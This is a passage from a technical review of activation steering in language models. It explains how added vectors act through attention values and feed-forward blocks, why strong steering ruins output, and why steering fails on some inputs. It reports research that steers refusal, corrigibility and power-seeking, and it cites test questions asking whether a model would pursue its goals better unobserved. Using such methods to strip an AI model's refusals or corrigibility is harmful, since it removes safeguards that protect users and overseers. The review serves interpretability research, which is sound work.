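The paper gives these losses as percentages, but they are percentage-point differences in success rate. Each test used 100 prompts, so the smallest differences could be chance. Still, for this behavior, changes to the attention pattern clearly matter much less than changes to the values, as expected from the derivation if the query term is small. The vector's direct effect on the values accounts for 73% of the total loss from freezing them, so most of the steering that passes through the values comes from the vector itself rather than from the changes it causes in earlier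 blocks.

The results are less clear on whether the value side matters more than the feed-forward blocks. Cheng and colleagues froze the values completely, but in the feed-forward blocks they removed only the vector's direct effect. The two direct effects, 47.00 and 45.17, are the fair comparison, and they are almost equal. Feed-forward blocks also receive more of the important connections than the values do. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge not examining these blocks in depth, so roughly half of the mechanism remains unexplained.

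Their analysis of the value side shows how a head can turn the vector into a direction that corresponds to recognizable words. Because v_c doesn't depend on the input, a head's matrices map it to a fixed direction, apart from normalization. Cheng and colleagues applied the unembedding to this fixed contribution for the most important heads in each model. In Gemma, using a vector trained to make the next tokens of suitable responses more likely, one head gave words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and another gave "integrity" and "honesty". Applying the unembedding to the vector itself gave nothing recognizable, and the same was true of the mean-difference vector in Llama.

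This may explain why Taimeskhanov and colleagues could predict the dominant tokens from the unembedding at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where heads must still translate the vector. However, the evidence is partly anecdotal, because Cheng and colleagues picked the words by hand from each head's top 20, and the full lists also contain unrelated strings such as "DockStyle". One head in Gemma worked against the steering, and its contribution could be interpreted only with its sign reversed.

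The steering signal is also redundant. In Gemma, setting a random 40% or so of a vector's entries to zero left most of the effect. When Cheng and colleagues used gradients to choose which entries to keep, they could remove about 85% of them in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama before performance fell substantially. A vector can therefore lose much of its content on its way through the network and still steer the model.

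The study covers only one behavior, refusal, and only the layer in each model where mean-difference steering worked best, so it can't explain why steering fails at other layers. Cheng and colleagues also traced connections only for prompts on which steering had succeeded. Refusal may be a favorable case, since a model can begin a refusal with a few stock words and doesn't need to look up anything new in the prompt.

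### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues provide an independent check, having trained vectors with a different method, on a different task and in different models. A vector added at the last layer passes through no further blocks, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others, much as in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly made the response more likely to begin with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step" and the effect was smaller.

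One layer earlier, the vector passes through a single attention block and a single feed-forward block, so Sinii and colleagues could test each route separately. In Qwen, adding the vector after the attention block preserved over half of the gain. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest. A vector trained after the attention block did as well as one trained before it. The value term αv_c explains this result, because the head adds the same vector regardless of its attention weights.

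The results for Llama were less clear. Adding the vector after attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained to act after attention still worked equally well, so either attention isn't needed or several heads contribute together. Sinii and colleagues note that middle-layer vectors, which often work better, are harder to trace to one component.

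They also found that in Qwen, a trained vector raised the average score to between 35 and 40% at every layer except 23, 24 and the last. Bigelow and colleagues, by contrast, found that mean-difference steering usually works at only one or a few layers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that later layers can carry a useful vector through from almost any layer, and that part of the difficulty is finding such a vector by averaging at a given layer.

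### When redirected attention matters

Attention patterns matter more when researchers steer queries directly. Torop and colleagues prove that adding a mean difference to the normalized input of an attention block is the same as steering every head's queries and values with one shared strength. They remove this restriction by computing separate mean differences for each head's queries and values and choosing a separate strength for each.

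They tested truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method did best in 13 of 16 comparisons, and in 10 of those 13 the winning version steered queries. The table shows some of the results for Llama. GPT-4o rated corrigibility on a scale from 1 to 4. The open-ended score is the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Where they added the mean difference | Corrigibility | Truthfulness, multiple choice | Truthfulness, open-ended |
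|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.94 | 72.0% | 46.1% |
| Residual stream, at layer outputs | 2.78 | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| Input of feed-forward blocks | 1.94 | 72.0% | 58.8% |
| Input of attention blocks | 2.99 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Queries only | 3.29 | 84.4% | 65.8% |
| Values only | 2.93 | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| Queries and values | 3.49 | 84.4% | 80.7% |

Steering queries worked better on multiple-choice questions, while steering values worked better on open-ended ones. Torop and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so directing attention to the right place is enough. Adding the vector only to the input of the feed-forward blocks did little, although Cheng and colleagues found that removing it from that input led to a 45-point drop. The results may differ because these blocks need both the vector and the attention block's response to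 it, or because the two studies used different behaviors and models.

Another result may explain why freezing attention patterns weakened steering so little in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Torop and colleagues looked for the largest strength at which no more than 3% of responses became ungrammatical or incoherent. (For truthfulness, they used the strength that worked best.) The strengths they found were 3 to 8 times as large for queries as for values. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes both with the same strength α, so the values reach their limit while the queries are still far below theirs. Redirected attention may therefore contribute little to ordinary steering because α is too small, even though it can have a large effect on its own. Some of the gain from using separate strengths for queries and values may also come from having more settings to tune, though Torop and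 colleagues chose the settings on validation data and reported results on separate test data.

Redirecting attention can make a model overlook information in its prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that a head typically places 80% of its attention on fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250. Steering the queries often moved attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths. In one math problem, a steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt.

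Making v_q perpendicular to all differences between keys would stop it from changing the attention pattern, but would also remove the intended effect, because steering queries affects the output only through that pattern. Luo and colleagues found that even a partial version of this fix, which removed directions accounting for 20% of the variation in the keys, eliminated most of the steering.

Their method, key-orthogonal projection, is more selective. It pairs heavily attended tokens with largely ignored ones, finds the main directions in which their keys differ, and removes those directions from the query vector. Attention can still move within either group. They apply the method only to the 20% of heads where steering would most disturb the balance between the groups.

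In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering raised corrigibility from 1.94 to 3.22 but cut accuracy on grade-school math problems from 75.2% to 22.5%. With the projection, corrigibility was 3.19 and math accuracy 66.6%. When the model had to retrieve a fact from a 16,000-token text, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with the projection.

Luo and colleagues limit their claim to query steering. Adding a vector to the residual stream in the same model cut math accuracy even further, to 14.0%. But this changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks all at once, so redirected attention may not be the cause. Cheng and colleagues' freezing experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured only refusal. Freezing the attention patterns during ordinary steering and testing math would show how much of the damage comes from redirected attention.

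## Why strong steering ruins the output

Steering can redirect attention and make a model overlook part of its prompt, but that doesn't obviously explain why strong steering produces incoherent text. Researchers offer two explanations. One is that when the next block rescales the activation, the added vector makes up most of it and the original content shrinks. The other is that steering moves the activation into a region the model never encountered in training, where the later layers compute nonsense. Both predict that the damage grows with steering strength, so much of the evidence fits either.

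### How normalization shrinks the original content

Suppose an activation has length 10, and we add α times a steering vector that has length 1 and is at right angles to it. The steered activation has length √(100 + α²), and its direction has turned by an angle whose tangent is α/10. Normalization then rescales it to a standard length. The table shows how much of the original activation and of the steering vector remains if that length is 1.

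| α | Length before normalization | Turn | Original content | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.7° | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 26.6° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 45.0° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 63.4° | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 84.3° | 0.10 | 0.995 |

At α = 1 the original content shrinks by only half a percent. This reduction grows with α² at first, as the model's loss on real text does near zero strength. The vector's share grows almost in proportion to α, then bends and levels off below 1. Any readout that is linear in the normalized activation goes through the same stages, which Xu and colleagues measured in log-odds.

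The bottom rows are realistic. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to have an effect, which turns the activation by about 45 degrees or more.

The same α turns some tokens more than others. At α = 5, a unit vector perpendicular to the activation turns an activation of length 10 by 26.6 degrees and one of length 5 by 45 degrees. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle–Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how much activation lengths vary in seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation was 12.5% of the mean for generated tokens but 140% across all prompt tokens. Much of that spread comes from the first token, whose activation can be far longer than the rest,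 so a vector that turns generated tokens substantially may hardly turn the first one.

### The limit of very strong steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens in a real transformer, with attention and feed-forward blocks, as α grows without limit.

1. Every block reads a normalized activation. The size of its input is bounded whatever α is, and so is the size of its output.
2. The later blocks together therefore add only a bounded amount to the residual stream, while αv keeps growing.
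3. The last normalization divides the sum by its length, which is roughly α times the length of v. The prompt's content and everything the later blocks added shrink toward zero.
4. Only Norm(v) is left, so the scores approach the unembedding applied to Norm(v), or to Norm(−v) for negative α.

In the limit of strong steering, the model makes the same prediction after every prompt and at every step, so its loss on web text levels off. Sampling from this fixed distribution produces words with no grammar, and always choosing the most likely token repeats that token forever.

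The limit may also explain why the model's answers drift toward chance outside the range where Bigelow and colleagues' belief model applies. The correct answer is "Yes" for half of their questions and "No" for the other half, so a model that ignores the question will be right half the time.

But the theorem doesn't determine how large α must be before the text becomes incoherent, or what the later blocks do as α grows toward that point. At α = 10 in the table, the original content keeps 71% of its length, and it isn't obvious why that wouldn't be enough for a model to write a sentence.

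### The region later layers can handle

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed version of the region account. They split the effect of steering into its effects on preference and utility. For each question, they record the probabilities of two answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two.

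Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%, though real answers of more than a few words are much less likely. The preference is log 3, or 1.1, and the utility is log(0.04/0.96), or −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 1.8% and 0.2%, the preference rises to 2.2 and the utility falls to −3.9. Utility measured this way is only a rough stand-in for coherence, because it also falls if steering shifts probability to a good third answer.

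Two assumptions follow. On inputs that the model handles well, the activations at a given layer lie near some low-dimensional surface, and the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. Xu and colleagues represent the average reliability at strength α by a factor between 0 and 1:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the surface, L sets how far steering can go before reliability drops, and p sets how steeply it drops. Each has one value for positive α and another for negative α. The two curves are then

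preference log-odds = (aα + c)·D(α) + b

utility log-odds = g·D(α) + k

Preference rises with α until falling reliability outweighs the gain. Utility can only decay, because Xu and colleagues assume that the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction utility depends on, so utility has no term that rises with α.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. For mean-difference vectors, the curves accounted for 97 to 98% of the variation in preference and 98% of the variation in utility. The curves also fitted models whose behavior the researchers had changed by retraining some of the weights, though in one case they accounted for only 83% of the variation in preference.

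This is weaker support than it appears. The preference curve has nine adjustable constants, and the fits use no measurement of an activation's distance from the surface. Worse, the formulas follow from normalization alone.

1. The squared length of h + αv is |v|²(α − α₀)² + |h⊥|², where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to v and α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is shortest.
2. Dividing by the length therefore multiplies everything by (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−1/2), up to a constant, where L = |h⊥|²/|v|².
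3. A linear readout of the normalized activation has the form (aα + c)·D(α) + b, with p = ½. If v is perpendicular to the readout, a is zero and the utility curve remains.

In the example with length 10, α₀ is 0, L is 100, and D(α) is the column for the original content. The derivation is exact only at the end of the network because it ignores what later blocks do. But it doesn't require a surface, so we can't tell the two accounts apart from a good fit alone. The fitted constants might distinguish them, because normalization alone would give p = ½ and the same α₀ and L on both sides of zero.

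Xu and colleagues also used the split to design a training method, SPLIT. It learns a vector instead of averaging activations, and minimizes

λ₊·loss₊ + λ₋·loss₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (loss₋ − loss₊))

where loss₊ and loss₋ are the model's losses on the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term widens the gap between them, which is the preference, until it reaches θ.

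On AxBench, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following instructions and fluency combined. Mean-difference vectors scored 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen, and SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 in both. But vectors trained with an earlier objective, RePS, scored 1.56 and 1.64, so most of the gain comes from training the vector rather than from the SPLIT objective in particular. The SPLIT objective also doesn't refer to a surface, so its success doesn't show that one exists.

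### Moving steered activations back

Luo, Feng and colleagues tested the region account more directly by training a diffusion model on a billion natural activations from the middle layer of a Llama model with 1 or 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise step by step. To repair a steered activation, they mixed it with an equal amount of noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should resemble a natural activation while keeping most of the steered content.

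With the repair, steered text showed more of the concept at the same level of fluency. This held for 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features from a learned dictionary, and for persona vectors for three traits in Llama 8B. A vector for "evil" at strength 3 with the repair produced text as fluent as at strength 2 without it. Luo, Feng and colleagues steered sentiment with mean differences in the smaller model. There, diffusion models trained with more computing power gave better results, and the repair helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

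The region account predicts this result, but the result doesn't rule out the normalization account. The original content is still present in h + αv, but the steering vector outweighs it. If the repair shrinks the steering vector's part relative to the rest, the original content will make up more of the normalized vector, so the normalization account would also predict better fluency. However, the concept also came through more strongly at equal fluency, which suggests that the repair does more than undo some of the steering.

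*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) changes the model instead of the activation. The later layers of its transformer keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, which could remove whatever steering adds that doesn't fit the code. As steering strength rose, this model lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary transformer, and its peak concept score was higher, at about 0.23 against 0.18. The sparse code is a plausible explanation, but models with different architectures may differ in robustness for other reasons.

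### Rotating instead of adding

If strong steering ruins the output because adding a vector changes the activation's length, one could instead rotate the activation and keep its length fixed, as several groups have proposed. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the activation within a plane that contains the target direction and leaves its components outside that plane unchanged. Adding a vector and removing a direction are both special cases of this method. Vu and Nguyen argue that changing only two dimensions protects other features and keeps the text coherent.

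Spherical steering (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) turns the activation toward the target along the shortest arc. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes a later method, COAST, that drops the restriction to a plane. COAST fixes the activation's length and its alignment with the target, then searches for the point that disturbs other features least on average.

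The version of spherical steering that Aparin and Gaintseva tested sets the alignment directly. Let s be the steering vector scaled to length 1, u the direction of the part of the activation at right angles to s, and r the activation's length. The steered activation is

r·(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

where γ is the target cosine with s, between −1 and 1. For the activation of length 10, γ = 0.45 gives 4.5s + 8.9u. Adding 5s gives 5s + 10u, which points the same way but is 11.2 long instead of 10. The next block normalizes both and reads the same input.

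The original content therefore still shrinks under rotation. Rotation removes only the extra length, which helps only if length matters for some other reason.

### Does length carry information?

The case for rotation depends on concepts being encoded in an activation's direction and not in its length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on full activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the length alone. The table shows the probes' accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

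| Dataset | Full activation | Direction only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

Scaling to length 1 caused almost no loss, and the length alone was close to useless. The same held in the other models, including Gemma, where lengths vary most. This settles the question for these concepts, though four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity are a narrow sample.

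They then steered each model three quarters of the way through its layers, using a mean difference from 256 contrastive pairs. In one comparison, they chose a separate α for every token so that adding the vector reached the same γ as spherical steering, and the two methods differed only in the length of the resulting activation. The methods performed alike at low γ. At high γ, spherical steering, which keeps the length fixed, raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss on real text) and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, much more than adding the vector did.

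To check that length was responsible, they multiplied the spherically steered activation by a factor β. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets.

| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

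At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer nearly halved the perplexity, while scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Even so, an 84-fold rise in perplexity means the model's output is ruined. The change in the activation's angle causes most of the damage, and its length only affects how severe the damage is.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so that a strong concept leaves room for other information. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, because the next block reads exactly the same input whatever β is. A better explanation may be that the block adds its output to the residual stream, and the longer the stream, the less that output counts. If so, lengthening the activation helps because it mutes what later blocks compute from a strongly turned activation. Their output must then be doing some of the harm, as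 the region account predicts. The shrinking of the original content can't account for the difference, since γ fixes its share. (The later blocks might instead push the activation further toward the concept, but then the task scores should probably have moved more.)

They also found that when they added one fixed vector to every token, restoring the original length afterward made almost no difference. Rotating every token by the same angle also preserved length, yet at high strengths it raised perplexity much more than adding the vector did. How the rotation is distributed across tokens therefore seems to matter at least as much as length. Part of the reason may be that the first token's activation is very long, so a fixed vector barely turns it, while a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other. Rescaling steered activations to their original length, one of the safeguards described in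 *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), may help little.

### What would separate the two accounts

The explanations predict different results for steered activations that have turned by the same angle but ended up in different places. If the damage comes from shrinking the original content, these activations should all give about equally bad output, but if it comes from leaving the natural region, those that land near natural activations should give better output.

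Steering one trait in both directions roughly makes this comparison, because strengths of α and −α turn activations equally far if they start out nearly perpendicular to the vector. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering toward an extreme persona than toward neutral responses. This favors the region account, since ordinary text presumably contains far more neutral writing than writing by psychopaths. But the activations may not start out nearly perpendicular to the vector, and the language model that scored coherence may have given text lower scores for being unhinged.

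Aparin and Gaintseva kept γ and the activation's length fixed and turned the rest of the activation toward various third directions. The original content shrank by the same amount whichever direction they chose, so the normalization account predicts equal damage. If damage depends on plain distance from natural activations, the region account predicts that random directions do the most damage and directions along which activations naturally vary a lot do the least. Instead, random directions did the least damage and the high-variance directions did the most.

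The most likely reason is that later layers respond strongly to the directions in which activations usually vary and mostly ignore the others. Turning an activation along one of the usual directions gives the later layers an input that they can process but that represents the wrong context. Neither account, in its simple form, allows for this kind of damage.

A cleaner test would need a measure of how natural an activation is. Luo, Feng and colleagues suggest using the loss of their diffusion model, which should be high on unusual activations. One could steer a model with many vectors, group the steered activations by the angle they have turned, and check whether perplexity rises with the diffusion loss within each group. If it does, the region account explains something that normalization can't, but if perplexity depends only on the angle, the region account adds nothing to the explanation.

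## Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Even at strengths too low to garble the text, a steering vector can shift a model's behavior in the intended direction on some prompts and in the opposite direction on others. Early papers mostly reported averages over many prompts, which hid this problem. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured the effect on each prompt separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), and found that for several behaviors, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts.

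### Measuring the effect on one input

Tan and colleagues used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test chatbots' personalities, opinions and risky tendencies. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behavior being tested. For instance, one question asks whether the model would say it can reach its goals better by working unobserved. The researchers built mean-difference vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat from part of each set and tested them on questions they had held back.

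They measured the effect in three steps.

1. Subtract the score of the other answer's token from the score of the wanted answer's token. This gives the log-odds of the wanted answer against the other one.
2. Repeat this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.
3. Fit a straight line to the results. Its slope is the steerability.

If the log-odds for a question are −2.0, −1.2 and −0.4 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, its steerability is the slope, 0.8. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

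The flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1 can't explain the differences between questions, because the measurements are in log-odds. The linear representation hypothesis predicts the same shift in log-odds on every input, so every question in a set should have the same slope, and the share of anti-steerable questions should be either 0 or 100%.

The slopes varied widely across inputs for every behavior, and some were negative. For behaviors that were easy to steer, such as accepting a harmless change of goals, the slopes clustered around a single value. For harder ones, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, they often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

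The vector therefore doesn't always shift the log-odds by the same amount on every input, though a constant shift may still describe the average. If four questions have slopes of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, their average log-odds still rise in a straight line with a slope of 0.75. This may be why a constant shift worked so well in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which they fitted to averages over many prompts. But the average won't necessarily move in the intended direction for every behavior.

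### Answer format and stubborn behaviors

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter marked the wanted answer, steering worked better for some behaviors when that letter was A and for others when it was B. It also tended to work better when the wanted answer was "Yes" than "No". These two factors explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviors but little for others.

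A format bias could produce the two clusters. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the wanted answer and also adds 1 to the log-odds of A over B. The log-odds of the wanted answer then rise by 1.5 on questions where it is A and fall by 0.5 on questions where it is B. If the wanted answer is B on half of the questions, that half is anti-steerable, although the average effect is positive.

Balancing the data evidently doesn't prevent this bias, and its source is less clear. In a balanced set, the difference between the activations for the letters A and B should cancel in the average, but the cancellation may be imperfect, or later layers may turn part of the vector into a preference for one letter.

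Other behaviors hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues checked whether they had steered these at the wrong layer, but the best layer was almost always the one they had already used. They suggest, but didn't test, that the question sets may have been too small or too poor, that the models may not represent these behaviors linearly, or that each set may mix several behaviors that the models treat separately.

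Behaviors that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation could equally mean that models trained on similar text represent the same behaviors in similar ways.

They also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions to show or avoid the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer without the instructions usually stayed easy to steer with them (rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), although steering had a weaker effect on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between two kinds of prompt if the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is a practical limitation, because people usually steer a model to get behavior it doesn't already show.

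### Difference vectors that disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of unreliability in the activations used to build a vector, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives more detail. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, Braun built a vector from 250 contrastive pairs and tested it at strength 1 on 500 other questions.

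Steering lowered the log-odds of the wanted answer on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures are more reliable than the second-hand estimate of 30 to 50%.

Braun and colleagues measured directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference vectors of the individual contrastive pairs. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and both relationships were statistically significant.

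To see how disagreement between pairs could cause failures, suppose four pairs give the difference vectors (4, 3), (4, −3), (4, 3) and (4, −3), each of length 5. Their average is (4, 0), which has length 4. If the second number only records whether the wanted answer was A or B, averaging helps by canceling it.

The four vectors in the table also have length 5, but their average is (2, 0), only half as long as before, because the last vector points against the others. The last column is based on the assumption that the model's answer to each question depends on the activation's component along that question's own difference vector.

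| Difference vector | Cosine with the average | Effect of adding the average |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| (−3, −4) | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The average effect is 0.8, compared with 3.2 in the first example. Steering four times as strongly would raise the average to 3.2, but the effect on the last question would be −4.8.

Braun's thesis reports how much the difference vectors cancel when averaged. A typical difference vector was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the difference vectors in a dataset were equally long, these ratios would correspond to average angles of about 60 and 76 degrees from the steering vector. But 500 vectors in unrelated directions would give a ratio of about 22, so the difference vectors have a lot in common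 even in the least steerable datasets, though what they share may not be the behavior.

The lengths of the difference vectors varied by similar relative amounts in all the datasets. This suggests that unreliable steering comes mainly from differences in direction, not from some inputs needing a much larger push than others.

### Separation as a predictor

The other predictor is the discriminability index, d′, which measures how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. It is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. For bell-shaped distributions with averages at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and about 2% of each class falls on the wrong side of zero. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1, and about 31% of each class falls on the wrong side.

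A higher d′ also correlated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Since agreement and separation correlate with each other, the data don't show which matters more. Separation may also predict steering less reliably in other settings. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bas and Novak (2025) in which separation often did not predict steering results.

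Braun's thesis reports that trained classifiers separated the positive and negative activations even for the least steerable behaviors. We can learn little about the model from this, because each classifier had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. When each activation has so many more numbers than there are activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

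Both predictors work at the level of behaviors, so they can indicate that a vector will be unreliable but not which questions it will fail on. The thesis also acknowledges that the results are correlations. A coherent representation of the behavior might cause both high agreement and reliable steering.

Making the difference vectors more consistent doesn't seem to be enough to improve steering. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they ended with an answer, included an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and included five worked examples. Prompts with instructions or examples gave more consistent difference vectors. For most datasets, ten pairs of prompts with instructions and no answer at the end gave a vector very close to the one built from all the pairs. But no prompt type produced clearly better steering than the others, and for every type, between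 29% and 43% of questions were anti-steerable.

The extra agreement may have come from the prompts rather than the behavior. If every positive prompt contains the same instruction, every difference vector contains the effect of that instruction. Leaving out the final answer also makes the vectors agree more, because they no longer contain the difference between the letters A and B. All the test questions used the original prompt format, which may have favored vectors built from it.

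### Four explanations for the variation

When the steering strength α is small, adding αv to an input's activation h changes that input's log-odds by about α·(v·g(h)), where g(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. Steering therefore shifts every input equally only if v·g(h) is the same for all of them. The explanations for why v·g(h) varies make different predictions.

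| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| The vector contains something besides the behavior | An irrelevant feature, such as the answer letter, predicts which inputs fail, and removing it from the vector fixes them |
| The concept has several directions | Inputs fall into groups, and a separate vector for each group works |
| The effect depends on a part of the activation specific to each input | Two inputs with the same difference vector can respond in opposite ways |
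| Some inputs are where the response is flat | Failing inputs barely move, and the same inputs fail with every vector |

Calculating g(h) for every question and comparing the gradients would directly tell these apart, but Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues measured the results of steering instead.

The format biases are the best evidence that the vector is contaminated, because a feature unrelated to the behavior predicts which inputs fail. But contamination from the prompt wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. In Braun's thesis, vectors for the same behavior differed a lot between prompt types, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet behaviors that were hard to steer with one prompt type were usually hard to steer with the others.

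Results for individual questions were much less consistent. A question that responded well to a vector from one prompt type often responded badly to a vector from another, and for some pairs of prompt types, responses to the two vectors were negatively correlated. This counts against the flat-response explanation, which predicts that the same questions fail whatever the vector. Tan and colleagues also found a cluster of clearly negative slopes for some behaviors, which is further evidence against that explanation because a flat response should give slopes near zero.

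A flat response could still explain some failures. Braun and colleagues counted a question as anti-steerable if its log-odds fell at all, so some failures may be tiny changes around zero. Very long activations could flatten the response, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths vary little among generated tokens, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. None of these studies directly tested whether failing inputs shared a starting point, such as the model already strongly favoring one answer.

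### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Gao and colleagues argue that steering would be inconsistent even with a carefully built vector. They still assume that concepts are directions, but they don't require independent concepts to be perpendicular, since a model has more concepts than dimensions.

Their theory defines an ideal steering direction for each input, called the input's axis. The axis is the difference r_c − r, where r is the input's activation and r_c is the activation for a fluent output that shows the concept. This difference is a sum of changes in many concepts, because an output that shows the concept will usually also differ in topic, tone or format.

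Suppose the axis is (4, 0), the sum of (3, 2) for the target concept and (1, −2) for everything else. The parts at right angles to the axis, 2 and −2, must cancel because the two vectors add up to the axis.

A steering vector built from other inputs will usually point slightly off the axis. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are equally far off it, but (3, 1) leans toward the target concept and (3, −1) leans toward the other changes. According to the hypothesis, (3, 1) brings out the concept more easily, while (3, −1) delays or suppresses it.

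With more dimensions, a vector can lean away from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues reduce these to a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept, and the other is the main direction in which the remaining concepts vary. The sensitive sector consists of the angles at which the target concept outweighs the rest. The cylinder in the name refers to the axis and the plane around it.

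They prove that the sensitive sector can't be determined from the input's axis and the steering vector. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) could come from a change in the third concept alone or from equal changes in the other two. Different mixtures of concepts can therefore produce the same axis but have different sensitive sectors.

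The theorem rules out only predictions that use those two vectors alone. Anyone with access to the model can calculate v·g(h) for an input before steering and learn whether a weak push will go the right way, so Gao and colleagues go further than the theorem when they call the sector "fundamentally unobservable".

They also claim that how far a steering vector extends into the plane can be inferred from the length of its component perpendicular to the axis. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions can be mostly perpendicular to the axis without extending into that plane at all.

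### Testing the cylinder

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. A language model labeled each answer to their open-ended prompts as showing the concept, normal, or corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 examples.

To look for the cylinder, they trained steering vectors with 20 maximum lengths to make one target sentence more likely on a single input. They took the main direction of variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. Then they moved around the plane and measured how likely the model was to produce the target sentence. Some sectors were better than others at every distance along the axis.

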